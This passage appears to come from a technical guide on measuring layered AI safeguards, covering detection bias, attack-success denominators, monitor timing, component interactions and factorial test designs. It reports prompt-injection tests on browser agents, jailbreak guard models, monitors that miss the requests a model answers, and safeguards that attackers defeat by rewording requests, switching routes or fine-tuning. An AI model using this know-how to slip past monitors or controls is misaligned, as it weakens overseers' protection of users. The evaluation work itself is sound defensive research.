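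Published groupings are a useful start but don't always make the distinctions an evaluator needs. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes training that shapes a model's behaviour from "detection and intervention" mitigations. The second category includes both noticing harm and acting on it, which the four questions separate. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 defences for AI agents, systems in which a model carries out a task by calling tools such as email or a file store. Nine of the defences work on the text going into the model, one limits the tools it can use, one checks the tool calls it proposes, and two clean up what the tools return. The paper classifies a defence that both inspects something and alters something by what it alters, a rule that settles most awkward cases.

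Claude in Chrome shows why a component's name is a poor guide to what it changes. This browser extension lets Anthropic's Claude models read pages, click links and fill in forms using the user's own logins. The main danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the model will obey them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, describes three defences. Anthropic trains the model on a growing library of attacks. Probes scan the web content that the model's tools return. A classifier reviews each action before it runs and blocks any that doesn't match what the user asked for.

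The probes change what the model does. They don't filter its inputs, because the suspicious content still reaches Claude, along with a warning to distrust it. The classifier acts after the model has chosen an action. Training can also change which inputs arrive, because an agent decides what to open. For example, an agent that finds its answer in the first email never reads the hidden instruction in the third. This makes the results for Claude in Chrome harder to interpret.

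### When the bundle changes what gets recorded

Suppose 100 harmful conversations occur in the month before a release, when the old review process catches 30% of them, and 60 occur in the month after, when the new monitor catches 80%. Recorded incidents rise from 30 to 48, a 60% increase, even though true incidents fell by 40%. With these detection rates, the recorded count would have fallen only if the true number had dropped below 37.5.

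Epidemiologists call this *detection bias*. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) separates the true outcome, Y, from the recorded outcome, Y\*. A treatment can affect Y\* by changing Y or by changing how hard people look for it. In one observational study, people who started taking statins had more diagnosed diabetes than people who didn't. Núñez and Matthews point out that patients on a new drug may see their doctors more often and get more tests, which could explain part of the difference.

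Safety programmes in hospitals run into the same problem. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* describes a course for trainee doctors. The hospital's reporting system registered 44 incidents in the eight months after the course, up from 19 in the eight months before. Treating these reports as a count of harm would make the course appear to have more than doubled it. *Patient safety in the operating room* also found more reports after an intervention, and attributes the rise to staff being more willing to report.

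The simplest remedy is to use the same detector for both arms. If the developer kept the earlier month's conversations, it can run the new monitor over them. In the invented example, the monitor would find 80 of the 100 old incidents and 48 of the 60 new ones, so the developer would measure the correct 40% fall without knowing the true totals. This works only if the monitor catches the same share of incidents in both months, which it may not do if attackers have since changed their methods.

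If the old conversations are gone, the evaluator can estimate each process's detection rate and divide the number of incidents it detected by that rate. To estimate the rates, they can, for instance, plant known incidents or have people read a random sample. Here 30/0.3 recovers the earlier total of 100, and 48/0.8 recovers the later total of 60. The result is sensitive to errors in the lower rate. If the old process had caught 20% of incidents instead of 30%, the earlier total would be 150.

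A third option is a *negative control outcome*, which the treatment cannot plausibly affect but which people record in the same way as the outcome of interest. Suppose a release adds a filter for cyberattack requests and doubles the number of staff who review conversations. The same reviewers also log spam, which the filter ignores. If logged spam doubles too, the extra reviewing probably explains much of any rise in logged cyberattacks. Núñez and Matthews stress that both outcomes must be detected in the same ways. They consider peptic ulcers an imperfect control for diabetes, because ulcers usually send people to a doctor with symptoms, while diabetes often turns up in routine screening. Similarly, spam logged by an automatic tool would be a bad control for incidents that people find by reading.

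Fixing the recording rules beforehand is better still. *Impact of a dual-prevention nursing risk-management system on in-hospital adverse events* used the same reporting templates and definitions in both arms, and someone outside clinical care checked the reports against medical records. Even so, according to the study, closer surveillance in the treated arm could have affected how complete that arm's reports were.

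Laboratory tests of AI systems avoid some of this, since every run leaves a full record, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two grading methods to the same 14,560 runs of an agent under prompt injection. The methods gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but one counted 298 partial successes and the other 1,060. An evaluator who graded the "off" arm by one method and the "on" arm by the other could report a large effect from a bundle that did nothing. Anthropic faced a similar problem when the model that had graded its browser tests in 2025 was no longer available. It regraded both old and new models with a replacement, so their results are comparable with each other but not with the figures it published earlier.

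### Noticing harm in time to stop it

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) distinguishes prevention, which changes the agent so that an attack cannot take effect, from detection, which monitors the agent without changing it. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 comes too late to stop the theft. A flag at message 1 doesn't count either, because nothing harmful has happened yet and a monitor that sensitive would keep interrupting ordinary work.

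This window can be short, with a median of ten messages when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests and two for prompt injections. The monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful runs from harmless ones well, scoring 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on the usual measure for the two kinds of attack. Yet every monitor timed its flags poorly when the goal had been split up, which wouldn't show up in a report that gives only the share of harmful runs flagged.

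A late flag is still useful when a monitor feeds a log, because staff can close the account or repair the damage. If the monitor is supposed to block, the evaluator should count only flags that arrive in time and check that the block follows. Pramod and colleagues also built 1,644 runs in which the agent refuses the harmful request. Stopping one of those runs prevents no harm, even if the flag arrives in time.

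### Counting only the attacks that reached the model

Anthropic's August 2026 results for Claude in Chrome give attack success rates as a share of only the attacks that reached the model. The test was built on attacks by professional red-teamers, people hired to attack the system. With no other safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5. With the probes available in November 2025, 16.7% still succeeded against Opus 4.5. With the current probes and the action classifier, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

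These improvements are large, but they can't all be credited to the safeguards. Between Opus 4.5 with its probes, at 16.7%, and Opus 5 with its safeguards, at 0%, the model changed, the probes improved and a classifier was added. Opus 5 with no safeguards already did much better than Opus 4.5 with them.

Anthropic explains in a footnote that some attacks never reach the model because its own actions lead it elsewhere. The company adds that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5, although that model had the highest rate of successful ones. Anthropic's November 2025 figures for the extension also left out attacks that a model didn't encounter. The rate is a reasonable measure of how well a model resists an attack it has read. A user who wants to know how often attempted attacks succeed needs a different denominator, which can change the ranking. Here is an invented case with 1,000 attacks against each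 of two models.

| | Attacks launched | Reached the model | Succeeded | Success per attack that reached the model | Success per attack launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 3.0% |
| Model B | 1,000 | 800 | 64 | 8% | 6.4% |

Model B resists a larger share of the attacks it encounters, but its users suffer more than twice as many successful attacks. Of the real models, Opus 5 would have to encounter at least 4.6 times as many attacks as Opus 4.5 before its 3.8% became the worse result per attack launched, which seems unlikely. Publishing the number of attacks that reached each model would settle the question.

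The problem gets worse when the bundle affects which attacks reach the model. In another invented set of 1,000 attacks, 500 reach the model when there is no filter, and 100 of those succeed, a rate of 20%. A filter is then added that blocks 250 of the 500, all crude attacks that the model would have refused anyway. The same 100 attacks succeed, but now out of 250, so the rate doubles to 40% even though the filter hasn't changed the outcome of any attack.

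Statisticians call this conditioning on a *post-treatment variable*, meaning one that the treatment can affect. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains that such a comparison can show an association even if the treatment affects no unit's outcome, and even in a randomised trial. This happens when the treatment affects the variable and something else influences both the variable and the outcome. Here, the crudeness of an attack influences both, because crude attacks are easier for the filter to block and easier for the model to refuse. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing the arms at the same observed value of such a variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that value unchanged for each unit.

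Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, suggest a way out. One of their examples is police violence during traffic stops. Violence of this kind requires a stop, and a driver's race as the police perceive it may affect who gets stopped, so comparing only the stopped drivers misleads. An attack likewise has to reach the model before it can succeed. Their solution is to define the group by what would happen under one stated treatment, instead of by what did happen in each arm. If the treatment can have no effect outside that group, then

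effect within the group = overall effect ÷ the group's share of all units.

For a filter, the natural group is the attacks that would reach the model with the filter off. All other attacks fail whether it is on or off, provided the filter never causes an attack to get through that otherwise wouldn't. Of 1,000 attacks, 500 belong to this group, and 100 of those succeed with the filter off. Suppose a better filter blocks the 250 crude attacks and also 60 of the 100 that would have succeeded. Now 190 attacks reach the model and 40 succeed, so the success rate among attacks that reach the model rises slightly, from 20% to 21%. Across all 1,000 attacks, the success rate falls by 6 percentage points, from 10% to 4%. Since half of all attacks belong to the group, the effect within it is 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 points, a fall from 20% to 8%.

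Testers who can run every attack against both configurations don't need the formula to find the group, though they may need to run each attack several times, because an agent can take a different path every time. They can also design the test to avoid the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a browser test with 129 environments, selected so that the model always views the attack. This makes the denominator the same for every model, but a model gets no credit for staying away from hostile pages. The DeepSeek Harness assessment instead reports the stages separately. In 21.6% of its runs, hostile content reached the model but the attack did not even partly succeed, by the stricter of its two grading methods.

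When an attacker can try repeatedly, success can also be counted per attempt or per scenario. In the browser test the attacker got ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios. Sonnet 5 let through 0.93% of attempts when it reasoned before acting and 1.01% when it didn't, which slightly favours reasoning. But the attacker succeeded at least once in nine scenarios with reasoning and in seven without it. In a separate coding test, adding probes to Mythos 5 lowered success per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Such small differences may be noise. Still, the scenario count is more useful to someone facing an attacker who can keep trying, while the rate per attempt is more useful to an operator estimating the damage from many one-off attacks.

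### What a safeguard adds to a model that already refuses

Anthropic retired its older browser test because Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all scored zero on it without probes or classifiers. The test could not have shown any benefit from adding safeguards to those models, because there was no harm left to remove and they would have scored 0% whether or not the safeguards worked.

The 129-environment test shows that the measured benefit of safeguards depends on how often attacks succeed without them, even when that rate isn't zero. With reasoning on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. Probes and the action classifier brought both rates to 0%, a drop of almost 30 percentage points for Mythos 5 and less than one for Sonnet 5. An evaluator who tested only Sonnet 5 might conclude that the same kinds of safeguard were barely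 worth running.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, make the dependence exact by treating the model's refusals as a detector in their own right. They set a monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless requests as the model refuses, and then compare how many harmful ones each catches. Let π be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Let h_ref be the share of those refused requests that the monitor flags, and h_ans the share it flags of the harmful requests that the model answers. The monitor's advantage over the refusals is

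(1 − π) × h_ans − π × (1 − h_ref).

The first part covers requests that the monitor catches and the model would have answered. The second covers requests that the model refuses and the monitor misses. In a product that runs both, a refused request stays refused whatever the monitor does, so the second part doesn't count toward what the monitor adds, which is just (1 − π) × h_ans.

A monitor can flag most harmful requests and still prevent few harmful answers. In an invented example, a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and a monitor flags 90% of the requests the model refuses and 10% of those it answers. The monitor flags 74% of all harmful requests (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), but adding it to the model reduces harmful answers only from 20% of requests to 18%. On a model that never refuses, a monitor flagging the same requests would reduce harmful answers from 100% to 26%.

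How the evaluator labels refusals also affects the result. Across 15 models, Mishra and colleagues found that a monitor reading the model's activations just before it replied caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. This comparison overstates the monitor's advantage, because they identified refusals by searching for stock phrases and so counted some refusals worded differently as answers.

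Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the two groups directly. Karne gave the open model Gemma-4-31B 647 harmful requests from three public collections, eight times each. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors then scored the same requests. Four were separate models that read only the text, and three read Gemma's activations. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. Karne also reworded each request without changing its aim, and the number answered ranged from 12 to 340 depending only on the wording. The figures below are for the wording that the model answered most often, when it answered 340 requests and refused 307.

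| Monitor | What it reads | Flagged, of refused requests | Flagged, of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that the model answered than on those it refused. The attention probe was the best of the seven on refused requests and among the weakest on answered ones. It flagged roughly 290 requests, of which the model would ever have answered only about 75. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors responding to the same features of a request's wording, so that they tend to miss the same requests. The pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, although the strongest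 monitor there caught requests from both groups about equally often.

Splitting the requests in this way also conditions on something the system did, but it avoids the mistake of the previous section because Karne recorded the model's answers with no monitor running. Whether the model would answer without the monitor is a potential outcome under "monitor off", so switching the monitor on can't change it. If the bundle also retrains the model, the requests have to be split using the model's answers from before retraining.

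Karne tested whether adding a second monitor reduces misses, using 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed 108, but together the two flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. Loosening the best single monitor until it also flagged 1.8% reduced its misses to 116. Most of the apparent benefit of a second monitor therefore came from tolerating more false alarms.

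Limiting each pair to a 1% false positive rate removed the benefit, because both monitors then needed stricter thresholds. Among pairs that flagged a request when either monitor did, the best let 163 requests through, no better than one monitor alone. Averaging the two scores helped in only one of the 21 possible pairs, which let 133 through, and running all seven monitors together let 184 through. Retraining helped more than combining monitors. After training on reworded requests, both harmful and harmless, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of answered requests it had not seen before, up from 24%. It also flagged 9% of a set of harmless questions that merely contain alarming words, up from 0.4%.

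### Choosing an outcome and a denominator

Every comparison of this kind should count false alarms, because a system can reach a low attack success rate by no longer working. Chen and colleagues found that an agent with a stack of four defences let no attack succeed but completed only 5% of harmless tasks, compared with 80% without defences. With a stack of two, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.5% of harmless tasks. Each outcome in the table below therefore needs a matching measure of the harmless work the component disrupts.

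| Kind of component | What it changes | Suitable outcome | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Which inputs reach the model | Successful attacks; harmless requests blocked | All attacks launched, including those blocked; all harmless requests sent |
| Safety training | What the model does with inputs and, in agents, which content it opens | Harmful answers or actions; false refusals | The same attacks for both models, whether or not the model encountered them; all harmless requests |
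| Probe that warns the model | What the model does with suspicious content | Successful attacks; harmless tasks completed | Attacks that would reach the model with the probe off; all harmless tasks |
| Monitor that only logs | Whether anyone notices and records harm | Harms flagged; harmless conversations flagged | All harms found by planting or independent audit, in both arms; all harmless conversations |
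| Output filter, action classifier or blocking monitor | Whether a harmful answer or action takes effect | Harms stopped in time; harmless answers or actions blocked | Harmful requests that the model would carry out without the component; all harmless requests |
| Account suspension or human response | What happens after a flag | Later harm from the same users; harmless users suspended | All accounts assigned to each arm, flagged or not; all harmless accounts |

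## How a combination can do what no component does

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 safety stack as "more than the sum of its parts", which is a claim about how safeguards combine. To test such a claim for two components, an evaluator needs an outcome that both can affect, such as the share of all launched attacks that succeed, and must measure it with neither component, with each one alone, and with both. Comparing the whole bundle with no mitigations uses only the first and last of these four measurements.

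### Interaction on two scales

Let p00 be the attack success rate with neither component, p10 the rate with only an input filter, p01 the rate with only safety training, and p11 the rate with both. *Interaction* is the extent to which one component's effect depends on whether the other is present. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, measure it on two scales:

- **Additive scale:** p11 − p10 − p01 + p00. This is the joint effect, p11 − p00, minus the sum of the two separate effects. Zero means no interaction.
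- **Ratio scale:** (p11 × p00) ÷ (p10 × p01). This is the joint relative risk, p11 ÷ p00, divided by the product of the two separate relative risks. One means no interaction.

Safeguards are meant to lower the rate, so a negative additive value or a ratio below 1 means that the pair does better than expected from the separate results. The two scales can give different answers, as in these two invented products.

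| | Neither | Filter only | Training only | Both | Additive interaction | Ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% | +10 points | 1 (none) |
| Product 2 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0 (none) | 0 |

In product 1, the filter halves attack success whether or not the model has had safety training, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But it stops 200 of every 1,000 attacks on the untrained model and only 100 of every 1,000 on the trained one. In product 2, the filter lowers attack success by 20 percentage points in both cases, which halves the untrained model's rate and reduces the trained model's to zero.

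A combined effect can be larger than expected on the additive scale but smaller than expected on the multiplicative scale. In data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.50% with both. The joint risk is about 3 percentage points higher than it would be if the separate effects added, but 0.78 times what it would be if they multiplied.

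If both components have any effect, they must interact on at least one scale. A developer who says "our safeguards interact" therefore tells readers very little without naming the scale. "More than the sum of its parts" is more specific because a sum implies the additive scale, and neither invented product meets that description.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, but using the additive one to decide who should get a scarce treatment. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. A company with enough human reviewers for only some of its products faces the same choice. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a third scale, based on odds ratios, on which even product 1 shows a slight interaction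 (1.19).

The four rates must also come from comparable attacks. Suppose a company randomises the filter across its products but lets each team choose whether to use the safety-trained model. If the filter works better on the trained models, the company learns where the filter is most useful, but it can't conclude that training makes the filter work better, because the teams that chose trained models may face different attackers. VanderWeele and Knol give the similar example of a drug whose effect varies with hair colour because hair colour is associated with some gene, so dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect.

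### Two routes to the same harm

Suppose attackers can reach a harmful result by route A or route B. The filter closes route A and safety training closes route B. Of the attackers, 60% have the skill to use either route and 40% can use neither (all numbers here are invented). Anyone who finds one route closed tries the other. The attack success rate is then 60% with neither component, 60% with either one alone, and 0% with both.

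Suppose the evaluator uses a fixed set of 1,000 attacks, 500 by each route, and 60% of them succeed when their route is open. These attacks can't switch routes, so each component alone halves the success rate. If 900 of the attacks used route A, the filter would look very effective and the training nearly useless.

| Test | Neither | Filter only | Training only | Both | Additive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
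| Attackers who switch routes | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% | −60 points |
| Fixed attacks, half by each route | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed attacks, 90% by route A | 60% | 6% | 54% | 0% | 0 |

The software and the bundle's effect, a cut of 60 points, are the same in all three rows, but each component's effect depends on how the tester chose the attacks. In practice, some attackers will switch routes and others will give up. If a share s can switch and the rest divide evenly between the routes, the success rate with one component is 30 × (1 + s)%, and the additive interaction is −60 × s points. If half can switch, each component alone cuts the success rate from 60% to 45%, and the interaction is −30 points.

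VanderWeele and Knol use the term *pure interaction* for cases where one component has no effect unless the other is present. This kind of interaction appears whatever scale is used to measure the effects. Their example is a set of genetic variants that seem to affect lung cancer only in people who smoke.

The filter and the trained model can produce this effect without exchanging any information. VanderWeele and Knol describe a hypothetical disease that develops only when two proteins are both missing. One gene variant stops the body making the first protein, and another stops it making the second. The variants interact statistically, even though the proteins are absent and so can't interact physically. The attacker links the filter and the trained model, because an attack needs only one open route.

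VanderWeele and Knol also show when averages are enough to prove that some individual cases need both factors. For safeguards, the relevant average is the percentage of attacks that fail. If this failure rate with both components is higher than the two separate rates added together, the pair must stop some attacks that neither component stops alone. Against attackers who switch, the failure rate is 40% with no safeguards, 40% with either component alone and 100% with both. Since 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, at least 20% of attacks are stopped only by the pair. If neither component ever helps an attack succeed, the evaluator can add back the 40% that fail with no safeguards, which raises the minimum to 60%. On the evenly split fixed test set, the same calculation gives 100 − 70 − 70 + 40 = 0, which is correct because one component is enough to stop each of those attacks.

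### Redundant, idle and conflicting components

Two components can also be redundant, so that either gives the whole effect. Suppose, in another invented example, that attack success is 60% with neither the filter nor the training, and 10% with either or both. The additive interaction is +50 points. A developer who removed one component at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither matters, but removing both would bring the rate back to 60%. The opposite mistake is possible when attackers switch routes. Adding either component alone to an unprotected system then seems to achieve nothing, although removing either from the full bundle loses the whole effect.

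Most of these patterns occur in real safeguards. Chen and colleagues tested every subset of several defence stacks against prompt injection, using the same agent tasks. The counts below are successful attacks out of 240, converted from the published percentages.

| First component | Second component | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Additive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
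| Delimiters | SecInfer | 32 | 27 | 31 | 11 | −15 |
| Spotlighting | TaskShield | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 | +25 |
| InstructionPrevention | ToolFilter | 32 | 32 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | CommandSans | 32 | 1 | 21 | 8 | +18 |

Delimiters, which puts marks around outside content, and SecInfer, which uses a model to check that content, have little effect separately, but together they stop about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and TaskShield, which checks the agent's proposed actions, are nearly redundant because either one stops most attacks and leaves few for the other to stop. In the third pair, ToolFilter, which limits the tools available to the agent, accounts for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. InstructionPrevention, which reminds the agent of its task, has no measurable effect alone and adds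 almost nothing to ToolFilter. Differences of one or two attacks in 240 could easily be chance, but the broad patterns are clear.

In the last row, a bundle does worse than its best part. Delimiters and ToolFilter together let one attack succeed. Adding CommandSans, which deletes command-like text from tool outputs, raised this to eight. A difference of seven attacks would be weak evidence alone, but Chen and colleagues also found that CommandSans was deleting the marks that Delimiters had added, which is a likely cause. When they changed the stack to preserve the marks, no attack succeeded. CommandSans therefore helps an undefended agent, reducing successful attacks from 32 to 21, but does harm when added to this pair without that change. VanderWeele and Knol call a change of direction like this a *qualitative interaction*. Like a pure interaction, it doesn't depend on the scale.

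Components can also interact in ways that disrupt ordinary work. The undefended agent completed 32 of 40 harmless tasks. It completed 27 with Spotlighting and 29 with CommandSans, but only 8 with both. Adding the separate losses would predict 8 lost tasks, but the pair lost 24. In one task that Chen and colleagues traced, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans skips text shorter than eight characters, but Spotlighting's markers had already lengthened the title past that limit. CommandSans then deleted "Help" as if it were an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". Running CommandSans before Spotlighting fixed the problem.

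Safeguards that do similar jobs often overlap. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested guard models, which check a chatbot's answers, on two older chatbots, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by an average of 67.0% and WildGuard alone by 70.8%. The combined reduction can't equal the sum of these, which is more than 100%. Together the two guards achieved 83.7%, and adding two more raised this only to 87.6%. As in Karne's tests of monitors, the later guards mostly catch what an earlier one has already caught.

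Applying two components in a different order can change how they interact, too. Luo and Han also tried two ways of modifying the user's prompt, which cut attack success by 12.1% and 18.1% when used separately. Used together, they cut it by 30.5% in one order and 21.9% in the other.

Safeguards trained into a model can also conflict, because each round of training changes the same model. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences for safety, privacy and fairness in sequence to six open models. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second defence improved its own target but weakened the protection from the first. When one small Llama model had received safety training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, training it to forget private data raised attack success from 46.7% to 51.0%. The same privacy training lowered attack success from 29.5% to 25.9% when the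 earlier safety training had been adversarial. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the 57 conflicts may not recur in another run.

### Filtering the training data and adding later safeguards

The best-documented case of safeguards that cover different threats involves pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They tested the models on harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

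They compared this with *circuit breaking*, a safeguard added after pretraining. It trains the model to disrupt its own internal activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject, but not on other text. Both safeguards greatly reduced correct answers to direct questions, so a test with only direct questions would make them look largely redundant, but they performed differently against other threats.

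| Threat | Data filtering only | Circuit breaking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Largely resists | Largely resists | Largely resists |
| Further training on related text | Largely resists | Fails | Largely resists |
| Relevant passage supplied with the question | Fails | Largely resists | Largely resists |
| Further training and a supplied passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second threat matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and *fine-tune*, or train further. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text (a token is a word or part of a word). Circuit breaking soon wore off, even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, filtering gave little protection, while circuit breaking stopped the model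 from using the passage.

This resembles the two-route example. An attacker who can either fine-tune the model or supply a passage gets past each safeguard alone, but neither method works against both safeguards together. The resemblance ends when the attacker does both at once. None of the tested defences resisted that combination, so adding the second safeguard does not stop the attack. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the right passage may not gain much from having a model read it to them.

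Adding more safeguards didn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents containing false biology, expecting this to make the real knowledge harder to recover, but it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biology, which helped them guess the answers. They also discuss earlier studies of filtering for toxic text, in which safety-trained models were sometimes easier to attack if their earlier training data had been filtered. They propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. If so, whether filtering helps later safety training depends on what the developer filters out.

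*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports the finding on fine-tuning, though it used smaller models and medical knowledge as the stand-in. It removed individual tokens as well as whole documents from the training data. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a standard method of *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. The gap between filtering and unlearning widened as models grew.

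In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested what a second safeguard adds to filtering. They measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, adding unlearning after pretraining raised that amount to 1.47 times what filtering alone required, while actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining raised it to about 20 times. In a model roughly a tenth that size, suppression raised it only about threefold, so how much the second safeguard added depended strongly on the model.

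These figures measure the effect of adding suppression to filtering, which is what a developer who already filters needs to know. They don't measure how the two safeguards interact, because the main comparison has no model with suppression but without filtering. Suppression might work equally well alone. Even the twentyfold increase is only 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about a ten-thousandth of what the model was pretrained on.

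*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. It also recommends other defences, partly because filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

### Why a component may have no single effect

In the two-route example, adding the filter to an unprotected system that faces attackers who switch routes doesn't change attack success, but adding it to a system that already has safety training cuts attack success by 60 percentage points. The first effect is p10 − p00 and the second is p11 − p01. The second minus the first is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, which is the additive interaction. The filter therefore has the same percentage-point effect with or without safety training only if the additive interaction is zero.

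Averaging over many products gives one number, but that number depends on what else the products run. VanderWeele and Knol show that, if the presence of one factor is unrelated to the presence of the other, the average effect of the first is

(p10 − p00) + additive interaction × share of units that have the second factor.

The filter cuts attack success by an average of 15 points if a quarter of products use the safety-trained model, and by 45 points if three quarters do.

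VanderWeele and Knol also divide a joint effect into the part due to each factor alone and the part due to their interaction. In their example of a gene variant, smoking and lung cancer, the variant alone accounts for about 1% of the joint effect, smoking alone for 51% and the interaction for 48%. For the two routes, the split is 0%, 0% and 100%. For the redundant filter and training described above, it is 100%, 100% and −100%. The parts always add up to 100%, but in the last case they clearly aren't shares of credit. Dividing credit between components requires a further choice, such as how much weight to give each order in which a developer could have switched them on.

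The bundle's effect, p11 − p00, avoids this problem because it compares two complete configurations, so nobody has to decide what else should be running when a component is added. Once the outcome, the attacks and the versions of "on" and "off" are fixed, the bundle's effect has a single value, even when the effect of each component doesn't.

A component's effect is also well defined once the evaluator says what it is being added to or removed from, which usually follows from the decision being made. A developer considering dropping the filter from the full bundle needs p11 − p01. A developer with an unprotected model and enough money for one safeguard needs p10 − p00 for the filter and p01 − p00 for training. Against attackers who switch routes, both of these differences are zero, and the developer would do better to save the money until there is enough to buy both safeguards.

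## Choosing which configurations to test

The two-component examples above assumed that someone had measured all four on/off configurations. A bundle of k components has 2^k configurations, or 32 for five components and 1,024 for ten. Testing each one takes hundreds or thousands of attacks, plus harmless tasks to show what the safeguards disrupt. Evaluators therefore usually have to leave some configurations out, and their choice limits which questions they can answer.

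### Five designs

| Design | Configurations for k components | For k = 5 | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 2 | 2 | The effect of the whole bundle | The effect of any component |
| Add one to the baseline | k + 1 | 6 | What each component does for an unprotected system | The bundle's effect; effects that need two components |
| Remove one from the bundle | k + 1 | 6 | What the bundle loses without each component | The bundle's effect; components that can stand in for each other |
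| Full factorial | 2^k | 32 | All of the above, and every interaction | No on/off effect, but it costs the most |
| Half-fraction of a factorial | 2^(k−1) | 16 | Each component's average effect, if certain interactions are negligible | Which of two or more effects produced a difference |

An all-or-nothing test suits a decision about the whole bundle, such as whether to ship it. *Optimizing a Behavioral Sleep Intervention for Gynecologic Cancer Survivors* describes such tests as the traditional way to evaluate behavioural treatments with several parts.

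Even a test of one guardrail can involve two components, because the model behind the guardrail may also refuse. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured what share of the refusals credited to a guardrail actually came from it. The share was 0%, 41–45% or 99% in three settings that would look identical in a results table.

Add-one and remove-one tests are popular and require few runs. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that 16 of the 19 layered defences in its sample measured contributions by removing or isolating components. With three components, the two tests together cover all eight configurations (a full factorial), but with five they cover only 12 of the 32.

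In a remove-one test, the tester also has to specify what replaces the missing component. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* examines an arbitration stage that receives only the cases other stages send to it. If a tester deletes the stage, the system still has to handle those cases, for example by letting them all through or blocking them all. The stage's measured contribution ranged from 12 to 674 changed decisions, depending on how the tester defined switching it off. The paper recommends adding a second test that replaces the stage with one that always gives the same answer.

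### When adding and removing disagree

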